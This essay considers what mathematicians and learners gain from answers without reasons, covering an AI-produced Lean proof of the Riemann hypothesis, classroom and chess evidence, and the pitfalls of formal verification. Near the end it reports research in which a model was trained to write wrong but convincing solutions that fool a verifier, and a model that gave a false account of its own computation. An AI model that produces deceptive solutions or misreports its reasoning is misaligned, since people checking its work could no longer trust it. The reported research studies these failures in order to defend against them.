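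In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song simplified an AI model's work before publishing it. They posted a method for finding the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. It makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. People had looked for such a method for decades. On his blog, Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas, so readers never had to face the model's raw output. They put their names to the paper even though they claimed little credit for its central ideas. Tao and Sanderson want to encourage this kind of work, and the existing rewards seem to have been enough to motivate it, at least for a famous problem.

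We should not expect the same for all 372 problems in OpenAI's release. The Riemann hypothesis and the cheapest-network problem had large audiences of experts who already knew the background, while a typical open problem may interest only a dozen people. Case histories also give too hopeful a picture, because proofs that somebody explains lead to papers and blog posts, but ignored proofs leave almost nothing to report.

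### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1993 Graham, who had offered the $100, told Horgan he would find it "very discouraging" if somebody asked a computer whether the Riemann hypothesis is correct and it answered, "Yes, it is true, but you won't be able to understand the proof."

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version, in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge didn't publish a readable paper. He said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, which newspapers repeated, but admitted three days later that he had been joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof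 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. At an hour a page, reading it full-time would take 30 years.

There were also early reports of a human proof. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on a different approach for over a decade, hurriedly announced a 940-page manuscript the same day. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo says it has a number of problems and is far from ready.

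Mathematicians soon knew that Alpöge's proof was correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that two independently written checkers had accepted all of it by the same evening, one in under half an hour. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. The four-colour theorem waited 29 years for a formal proof, and in the meantime doubt gave people a reason besides curiosity to keep returning to it. Anyone who studies the Riemann proof now already knows it is correct, so it is a better test of whether people look for reasons when they are no longer in doubt.

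Some mathematicians started an online reading project, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), as soon as the code came out. It divides the argument into fourteen components. Much of the argument depends on one difficult estimate of certain sums over the primes, adjusted to measure how far the primes deviate from their expected frequency. The estimate bounds a combination of these sums by a quantity only slightly larger than √x, for every x in certain long intervals that begin arbitrarily far out.

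The ceiling matters because the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and each zero adds a wave to the sums. If the hypothesis were false, some zero would add a wave that grew faster than √x, for instance like x^0.6, which is ten billion times as large as √x when x is 10^100. Such a wave would eventually rise above the ceiling, so the estimate rules out zeros on one side of the critical line, and a known symmetry then rules them out on the other.

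The reading project calls these last steps well understood, and its organisers had a machine check them separately, assuming the estimate. The hard part is the estimate, whose proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. For x = 10^100, such a chain would have about 10^50 lifts. So by the end of the first day a patient number theorist could learn how the parts of the proof fit together, but not why the estimate holds.

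On the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first, about an idealised fluid without friction, had a human-readable proof written by its authors. The second was a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. People could technically read its paper, and the strategy was clear, but it still needed proper writing. The Riemann hypothesis came last. Its proof seemed to draw on the full power of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry, two highly developed areas of modern mathematics, and Tao expected it to take some time to digest. He thought it would help that there was at least a human author to talk to.

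Alpöge can give only limited help, however. He steered the early stages, but McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He intends to work out the argument and write it up properly, and he expects most of its length to prove unnecessary. McBurnett also quotes Buzzard's summary, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

So far, people have learned more from the proof about mathematics than about the primes. In March 2026 Tao had guessed that solving such a problem would take either new mathematics or a new link between fields. In October he thought that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who collected these predictions, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found only familiar kinds of mathematics in it. If that holds up, mathematicians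 will have learned that the existing tools were already strong enough and that people had been unable to put them together. An oracle could have confirmed the hypothesis without revealing this.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that people should be able to share and grasp a proof, so that each of them can check the reasons without trusting anyone. The proof's seventeen million lines of code don't meet that standard. The proof would also be incomplete under Tao's rule, since nobody could yet give an expert-level talk explaining all of it.

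The word "empty" goes too far, though. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof confirms hundreds of results that mathematicians had derived from the hypothesis. They had supplied readable arguments for everything except the hypothesis itself. Collas's word "residue" also goes too far, because a theorem that nobody can explain may still complete many explanations that people do understand.

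Graham expected mathematicians to be discouraged, and some were, though by AI's progress in general. *Calabi-Yau at 50* quotes one who said, shortly after OpenAI's October release, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem Gowers had spent considerable time on. According to The Decoder, he found this "not particularly pleasant", though he was glad to have the solutions. He was unhappy about losing the chance to solve the problems himself, a disappointment that a perfectly clear proof would not have prevented and that an oracle would cause every day.

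The opacity of the Riemann proof seems to have drawn people in instead. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. The talk came less than two weeks after the release and concerned the most famous problem in mathematics, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many of them will still be working on the proof in five years. They also had a proof to be curious about. If Graham's computer had answered only "yes", the hundreds of theorems that depend on the hypothesis would be just as secure, but Thorne would have had very little to explain.

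## What happens to learners and players who get answers without reasons

People who like looking for reasons are more likely to become mathematicians, so mathematicians' behaviour may not show what most people would do with an oracle. But pupils and games players have been getting bare answers from computers for decades, and researchers have measured what some of them learned.

### Marking answers right or wrong

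Suppose a pupil using a teaching program adds 1/3 and 1/4 and types 2/7. The program can mark the answer wrong without comment, give the correct answer (7/12), or explain that the pupil must convert both fractions to twelfths before adding them. The first response is a verdict on one statement, much like the oracle's.

Van der Kleij and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes*, combined 70 results from 40 studies of such feedback. They measured its effect on later performance in standard deviations, which reflect how widely students' scores vary. The last column of the table converts the average effects into percentiles, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

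| Feedback | Average effect | New position of a student who would have been at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 | 52nd percentile |
| The correct answer | 0.32 | 63rd percentile |
| An explanation or similar help | 0.49 | 69th percentile |

Explanations had their greatest advantage on the more demanding tests. Students learned almost nothing from a bare verdict, though on average it did them no harm. Individual effect sizes ranged widely, from −0.78 to 2.29, so a single experiment may find no difference. In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012) randomly gave Dutch students either a delayed right-or-wrong mark or the correct answer with an explanation, and found that the type of feedback had no significant effect.

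Later work supports the ranking. In *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022) compared 163 results from 77 experiments. Explanations were most likely to be the best feedback, both for remembering material and for applying it to something new, and right-or-wrong marks helped less than the other kinds. Feedback in general does help. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, Brummer, de Boer and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 digital feedback interventions.

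Mertens and colleagues also looked at programs that make students keep trying until they get the right answer. Students receive only a right-or-wrong verdict on each attempt, and the benefits ranged from small to large. On a question with four choices, at most three verdicts reveal the correct answer, so these students get more information than a single verdict would give them. They may also rethink the question between attempts, although some probably just click through the choices.

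Unlike PYTHIAGORA's users, these pupils couldn't ask follow-up questions. They also had to commit to an answer before they received a verdict, whereas the oracle's users can ask without thinking about the problem at all. The studies measured test scores, so they can't show whether a verdict made pupils more or less curious about the reason.

### Conviction by dragging

Geometry software such as Sketchpad and Cabri offers a better test of curiosity. When a pupil constructs a figure and drags one of its corners, the rest of the figure moves and the program updates the lengths and angles. After seeing a property hold during a few seconds of dragging, most pupils are sure that it always holds.

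De Villiers, who thinks PYTHIAGORA would not end proof, sees nothing wrong with this. In *The Role and Function of Proof with Sketchpad* (1999) he argues that mathematicians, too, are usually convinced of a statement before they prove it, and that it is futile to tell pupils to "make sure" of something they can plainly see. He found it relatively easy to make pupils curious by asking why they thought the result was true, and they were then content to treat a proof as an attempt to explain it.

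He and Vimolan Mudaly published a study of this in 2000, based on Mudaly's interviews with 17 South African pupils in Grade 9, aged about 14. *Proof and proving in secondary school* (Mudaly, 2007) describes the interviews in detail. Mudaly asked the pupils about a shipwrecked surfer who lives on an island shaped like an equilateral triangle and visits its three beaches equally often. Where should she build her house to make the total distance to the beaches as small as possible? All the pupils guessed the centre. Then they dragged the house around on the screen and saw that the total never changed.

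The learners were surprised, and generally said they were 90% to 100% convinced. Mudaly asked whether they wanted an explanation. Sixteen said yes at once, and the seventeenth agreed after some thought. One boy wanted it "so I can understand it".

A worksheet led them to the reason. Lines from the house to the three corners divide the island into three triangles. If each side of the island has length a and the distances to the beaches are x, y and z, the areas of these triangles are ½ax, ½ay and ½az. Together they make up the whole island, whose area is ½ah, where h is its height. So

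½a(x + y + z) = ½ah,

and x + y + z = h wherever the house stands.

Seventeen pupils were certain of a fact and still wanted to know the reason, which is evidence against the idea that people look for reasons only when they are in doubt. But it is easy to say yes to a teacher who asks whether you would like an explanation. In a second study, Mudaly asked ten older pupils whether they wanted to know why the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's sides always meet at one point. One replied, "I don't know... mmm... yes, maybe it will be interesting." None of the pupils had to give anything up to get the explanation, and Mudaly guided them through it. He thinks the results extend to most learners, but 27 interviews are weak support for such a broad claim.

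Dragging the house also gave the pupils more than a verdict, because it suggested to them that the total might be constant. Someone with an oracle could have asked whether the centre was the only best place and been told "no", but would still have had to think of asking about the total. In the second study, pupils had already seen that the perpendicular bisectors of a four-sided figure need not meet at one point. Comparing two answers led one girl to hope that an explanation would show her "why it was different".

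Dragging can miss a false conjecture, however. De Villiers and Nic Heideman described two conjectures about points that seem to lie on a straight line. Both easily pass the usual dragging test, but the exceptions became visible only when the figures were enlarged about a hundred times.

De Villiers, in *Proof in Dynamic Geometry*, gives an example of what pupils miss if they stop once they are convinced. Joining the midpoints of a kite's sides makes a rectangle, and dragging the figure in geometry software confirms it. In the proof, each side of the inner figure is parallel to one of the kite's diagonals, because it joins the midpoints of two neighbouring sides. The diagonals cross at right angles, so the inner figure has right angles too. Anyone who follows this can see that any four-sided figure with perpendicular diagonals will do, even without the kite's equal sides. De Villiers doubts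 that pupils would find this by experiment, because they would probably try only familiar shapes such as squares and parallelograms.

### The worry that pupils stop at the pattern

Other researchers feared that pupils would stop once they had seen a pattern. Hoyles and Jones (1998), in *Proof in Dynamic Geometry Contexts*, warned that British schools already encouraged pupils to collect examples and might use the software just to produce more. Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles surveyed about 2,500 high-attaining pupils aged 14 and 15. In their 2000 paper on the algebra questions, they reported that pupils expected formal algebraic arguments to get the best marks but themselves preferred arguments they found convincing and explanatory. Many pupils only checked examples when they had to write their own proofs, so they seem to have valued explanations that they could not always produce.

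Hoyles and Jones had some success with a class of 12-year-olds, who spent five months on and off building figures that kept their shape when dragged. One pair constructed a rhombus and wrote down why its sides had to be equal. But this was an above-average class whose teachers valued mathematical thinking, and the worksheet prompted the pupils to look at the sides, angles and diagonals. Hoyles and Jones thought the outcome might have been very different without that support. The researcher Reinhard Hölzl likewise argued that the software neither creates nor destroys the need for proof, and that much depends on how teachers use it.

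In *The role of contradiction and uncertainty in promoting the need to prove*, Hadas, Hershkowitz and Schwarz (2000) found that deductive explanations generally did not make students more convinced. They therefore designed activities to surprise students and make them uncertain, so that the students would need an explanation. An oracle would end the uncertainty but could still surprise anyone who had made a guess.

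In *Mathematical Reasoning in a Technological Environment*, Vincent (2003) used a similar surprise with Year 8 pupils in Australia. The pupils built a device of three hinged rods, with lengths 5, 2 and 5, whose outer ends are fixed 4 units apart. As the rods move, the midpoint of the short one seems to follow a straight line, but it strays from the line by about 0.01 units over a stretch 4 units long. When the pupils saw this in the computer model, they were astonished and decided they couldn't trust their eyes.

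Two of them, Anna and Kate, then studied a linkage that divides an angle into three equal parts. They were stuck until Vincent gave them a computer model that measured the angles. Three of the measurements were 27.9, twice that (55.8) and three times that (83.7), and Kate noticed that the first two added up to the third. To find out why, the girls dragged the figure and noticed a triangle they had overlooked. The largest angle was an exterior angle of this triangle, so it had to equal the sum of the other two, and they wrote a proof. The measurements helped because the girls were looking for a relationship and Vincent kept asking what they thought it was.

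### Chatbots that do the work

AI chatbots can give pupils whole solutions. In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of this on roughly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Some could ask GPT-4 anything while they practised mathematics, and others had no AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with unrestricted access did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI.

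A third group had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. This largely prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that it did not make students better at working unaided than those who had no AI.

Other tutoring trials had better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors for 165 pupils in five British schools. The AI was good at drafting questions that made pupils think. Pupils who had its help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The trial was small and exploratory, and its organisers either made the tutor or ran the platform.

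In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use an ordinary chatbot however they chose, and about 70% of them used it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

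Most of the AI users asked for explanations and did their own writing, but about 9% of them, roughly seven people, had the chatbot write for them. This group's first essays received higher ratings, but a week later, without AI, the advantage was gone. This comparison is much weaker than the main result because the group was so small and the students chose how to use the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes attribute the difference to incentives. If AI writes the essay, a student's own knowledge no longer improves it, so the student has less reason to learn. Rav's argument about mathematicians has the same form if one reads it as an argument about credit.

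Research on how people perform after the help stops gives his forecast some support. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading. When they later had to work without it, they did worse and gave up sooner. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps people need to know a good deal before they can learn from finished work.

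A full solution contains reasons that a student can study, but a student can also copy it without reading it. An oracle's verdict would leave nearly all the work to a pupil who has to prove that the midpoints of a kite's sides form a rectangle, so the harm that Bastani and colleagues found is better evidence about a machine that prints proofs. Their finding would apply to PYTHIAGORA if pupils had a program that extracted whole proofs for them, or if their homework required only a number, which they could find by asking yes-or-no questions that repeatedly halve the range. The GPT-4 of that time also made mistakes in school mathematics, which may have caused some of the harm.

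### A real oracle for chess endings

The endgame tablebases that chess players use are much closer to PYTHIAGORA. A tablebase is a database that labels every position with a few pieces as won, drawn or lost, assuming perfect play by both sides. It is always right and gives no reasons. Tablebases now cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

A computer builds a tablebase by working backwards. It starts with the positions in which the player to move is checkmated and labels them lost. It then labels a position won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until no labels change, and the remaining positions are draws. The method establishes every label without using any of the ideas people use to understand chess.

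A reader can still learn one of those ideas from three labels. In these positions, White has a king and a pawn and Black has only a king. White wins by getting the pawn safely to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. Letters stand for columns and numbers for rows, counted from White's side.

| White king | White pawn | Black king | Player to move | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | e3 | e6 | White | drawn |
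| e4 | e3 | e6 | Black | won for White |
| e4 | e2 | e6 | White | won for White |

The first two positions differ only in whose turn it is, so having to move must be a disadvantage. The kings face each other with one square between them. Kings may not stand on neighbouring squares, so each blocks the other, and whoever has to move must give way. In the third position White moves the pawn from e2 to e3, which leaves the kings where they are and forces Black to give way. Chess players knew this long before computers existed, but someone with only the labels could work it out by comparing them.

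Other endings have been much harder to understand. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position that they believed let a knight hold out against two bishops. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops nearly always win, though they can need up to 66 moves. John Roycroft, an English expert on endings, tried to learn this one from Thompson's data and described the attempt in a 1988 paper, "Expert against Oracle". He had plenty of correct answers and badly wanted to understand them, but he only partly mastered the ending.

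In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a chess ending with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side may need 243 moves to force a decisive capture. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé compared reading the moves to learning the meaning of life without understanding a word of it. The moves, like the number 7,825 in the colouring problem, may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

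The English grandmaster John Nunn, who has a doctorate in mathematics, learned a great deal from tablebases by choosing his questions well. For *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992) and later books, he had a computer search for instructive positions, such as those in which either player would be worse off having to move. The first two lines of the table above show a simple case. He then compared the positions, worked out what they had in common and explained it. He also used the tablebase to correct many mistakes in older books and avoid adding new ones. But he already knew a lot about endings, and he had readers who would pay for explanations.

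Most tablebases also record how many moves a win takes, which a bare verdict would leave out. The number matters in practice because a player who knows only which positions are won can move from one won position to another forever without getting closer to checkmate.

### Go professionals and AlphaZero's students

No tablebase covers the whole of Go, but since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, players have had programs far stronger than any human. These programs estimate each side's chance of winning and suggest moves, but they don't provide an explanation in words of what a move is for.

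In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after 2016. Professionals also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties.

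So access to superior answers did not make the professionals passive. But the study has no comparison group of professionals without such programs, and it judged play using the same kind of program the professionals were learning from. Someone who memorised the program's preferred moves would score well without understanding them. The rise in new moves suggests that the professionals did more than memorise, since an opponent soon leaves any memorised sequence, although some of the new moves may have come from programs.

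In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published a more direct test of whether experts can learn ideas from a machine. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples, then chose a set of chess positions to illustrate each one.

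Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Then they saw AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had considered, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better than before. With only four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. The grandmasters also saw sequences of moves, which contain more information than a verdict. Still, they seem to have worked out something general from answers without reasons, as Roycroft had tried to do, with the advantage that somebody had already sorted the examples by idea.

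### When answers led to understanding

In the more successful cases, people usually did some work before they received the answer. Mudaly's pupils guessed where the house should stand, and the grandmasters chose a move. When a guess turns out to be wrong, the surprise can make people want a reason. An oracle's users could, with very little effort, write down a prediction before each question, but they would not have to.

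Somebody also had to look for the reason. With the pupils, the teacher usually raised the question, and the teacher already knew the proof. Nobody could have done this for Roycroft, or could do it for mathematicians who asked an oracle about a new conjecture. At best, they would be in Nunn's position, with reliable answers, a good education and no one to consult.

Comparing answers helped both beginners and experts. Students learned almost nothing from a single right-or-wrong mark. Three labels, however, are enough to suggest why a king must give way. PYTHIAGORA's users could compare an unlimited number of answers, more than any of these learners had. But 243 moves of perfect play did not help Krabbé, because he could not tell which moves belonged together.

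The oracle's users would also lack one reason these learners and players had for seeking understanding. Pupils sit exams without a chatbot and chess players face opponents without a tablebase, so understanding helps them when they can't look up the answer. Mathematicians could always consult PYTHIAGORA, so they would have to want understanding for its own sake or because colleagues and students expected them to explain.

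## How AI systems differ from the oracle

PYTHIAGORA is always right, answers every precise question and never gives a reason. Current AI systems differ from it in all three respects, and they can also suggest questions. The table shows how each difference affects the arguments that the oracle would help by exposing false conjectures and that it would do harm by removing the reason to look for proofs.

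| Present AI systems | Case for help | Case for harm |
|---|---|---|
| are sometimes wrong | weaker, because a wrong "false" can make someone abandon a true lemma | weaker, because doubt is a reason to look for a proof |
| often find no answer | weaker, because many false conjectures survive | weaker, because many questions stay open |
| usually give a proof or counterexample | stronger, because people can check it and learn from it | mixed, because people have something to study but can't earn credit for the first proof |
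| explain an answer on request | stronger if the explanation is sound | weaker if the explanation is sound |
| can propose questions | little changed | weaker, because people are less likely to run out of questions |

### Wrong answers and missing answers

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a mathematician's account of working with an AI system, describes the system's typical failure as "fluent, plausible, incorrect output". An empty result can also mislead, because a program that misses a solution through a rounding error looks the same as one that finds nothing because no solution exists.

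Errors make a bare "false" much less useful. Suppose a mathematician thinks a lemma is 80% likely to be true, and asks a system whose verdicts are right nine times in ten (both numbers are invented). If the system answers "false", the chance that the lemma really is false is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

If she gave up on the lemma, she would be wrong almost one time in three. A counterexample she can check removes the doubt, so she needs more than a verdict from a fallible system. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. Their objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct.

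Unlike the oracle, AI systems usually fail to answer hard questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems that Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. Rav's forecast assumes that every question is settled as soon as somebody asks it, which is far from true of problems like these.

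Once an AI system finds a proof, nobody else can earn credit for the first one, whereas an oracle's verdict leaves that credit available. Mathematicians can then earn credit only for better proofs and explanations, and the AI system may be able to provide those too. The argument about credit is therefore stronger against a good AI system than against PYTHIAGORA.

Riehl told Science Friday in March 2026 that she had seen no examples of AI systems coming up with problems or "new mathematical universes to explore". In a modest sense, programs have been posing problems since the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti began to print conjectures about networks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind, that includes 171 taken from the conjectures of a later version of Graffiti. Riehl presumably meant something more ambitious.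 A program can easily produce statements that fit all the known examples, but somebody still has to pick out the important ones.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant can remove doubt about whether an AI system's proof is correct. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) states that a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used.

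Adamczewski and Bloom describe a strict version of the check. A person first supplies a trusted statement of the theorem. A program called Comparator then accepts an AI system's proof only if it proves exactly that statement, uses the same definitions, and relies on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator also rechecks every step with Lean's kernel, the core program that applies the rules of logic. Anyone who accepts the result must trust the kernel and Comparator, but not the AI system.

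The kernel can have bugs, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem on one in August 2026. But a more common problem is that the formal statement may not say what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would at least reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In the DeepMind collection, somebody had defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which the coefficient of every power of x is odd. Lean assigns the coefficient 0 to powers that don't appear, and 0 is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials was therefore true, however absurd.

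The collection now has 7,559 statements, and contributors have corrected 291 like this. In 252 of them, the mistake came from translating the statement into Lean, often because somebody left out a condition or misused "for every" or "there is". DeepMind regularly runs a program that tries to prove and disprove the statements, and it mostly finds faulty wording.

In November 2025, Aristotle, a program made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for number 124 on a list of Erdős's problems. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion the next day about whether this was a big deal, Buzzard said that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025). The statement contained an unintended extra condition, but the proof did not need it. Erdős had made a more serious mistake. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*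 quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed this before. Aristotle had solved the problem as written, which was weaker than the one Erdős had in mind.

Sometimes people must first agree on what a question means. In January 2026 Aristotle checked an AI-generated solution to problem 728, whose wording was vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it wasn't clear whether the solution addressed the version Erdős had intended. Members of an online forum worked out which version that was, and GPT-5.2 Pro then extended the argument to cover it. The answer to part of problem 741 depends on the definition of a set's "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system found the answer to be no under one definition and yes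 under another, and that the question is still open under a third.

One set of results suggests how often a correct proof from an AI system fails to answer the question in a meaningful way. In late 2025 experts graded 200 candidate solutions that a Google DeepMind system had produced for Erdős problems. In an online discussion of the results, Myers and Asher (2026) mention that 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Myers thought that formal proofs could have separated the two groups but couldn't have shown whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", so about four in five of the technically correct solutions were not.

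Readers also need to know which theorem the Lean code proves. Of about 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Xena found around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI avoided this difficulty by using a formal statement already in the DeepMind collection, with only technical changes.

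Machines have made proofs much quicker to formalise. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But checking a statement can still take a person a long time. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

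PYTHIAGORA's users would have the same problem. Someone who entered a claim based on the faulty definition of odd coefficients would read "true" and might rely on it for years. A proof would be suspiciously short, which would give them a chance to notice the mistake. On the other hand, an oracle would expose false statements more quickly, because it would answer "false" at the first request. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three statements that an AI system did not recognise as faulty while formalising a theory of machine learning. It kept trying to prove them and proposed ever more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

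### Strogatz and Litt on explanation

Strogatz expects computers to produce correct mathematics that people can't understand. Litt, who appeared on Science Friday with Riehl, asked why a system that could prove an impressive theorem shouldn't also be able to explain it well. He had spent part of the previous summer learning about hyperkähler geometry from a chatbot, and said a human expert would have got annoyed with his questions much sooner. Riehl went further and said that an AI system that produces a long, difficult proof hasn't finished its job until it explains the proof.

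Litt's question assumes there is an explanation to give. If no explanation of why the number in the colouring problem is 7,825 is short enough for a person to grasp, even a perfect teacher couldn't supply one. Strogatz could be right about such theorems and wrong about most others.

An explanation can also be fluent and wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Its two steps are the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. But at x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the claim. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think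 it had confirmed the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which consists of a paper for people and a separate proof in Lean. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, whereas the closest result in Lean requires five. Another bound has a different form in Lean, and the argument for it is substantially different. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but people who want to understand it will read the paper, which still needs ordinary peer review.

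They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the theorems of Dean and Naibo, this result concerns the worst cases and is little evidence of how often a careful reader would be misled.

Another worry is that an explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. That was a false account of what had happened inside the model, but a good explanation of why 36 + 59 = 95. Mathematicians also publish proofs that look nothing like the way they found them. An explanation of a theorem only has to be correct and clear enough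 to follow, and readers can check both for themselves.

Litt's optimism therefore seems reasonable when there is a short enough reason and somebody checks the explanation. He also said he could understand a machine's mathematics if he was "sufficiently motivated", so Rav's worry about motivation applies here too. Understanding also takes time. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but that a person can only go so fast as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it.

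The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious test of the disagreement. Two weeks after its release, nobody could explain why its central estimate holds. That seems to match what Strogatz predicted, but it is too soon to refute Litt.

### Training models to write clearer solutions

A system that can explain its answers may still explain them badly, because training often rewards only correct answers. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this can make solutions harder to follow. They trained a model on school word problems and asked people to judge, in a limited time, whether its solutions were correct. People made nearly twice as many mistakes when the model had been trained only for correctness as they did with less heavily trained versions.

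They then trained the model in a game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the other for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted as correct. After each round, the verifier trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones. As the training went on, people also became better at judging the solutions written in the first role, although the training had used only the verifier's outputs. The deceptive solutions became harder to judge.

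When Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to write clearer solutions, its accuracy improved only about half as much as when they rewarded correctness alone. They called this loss a "legibility tax".

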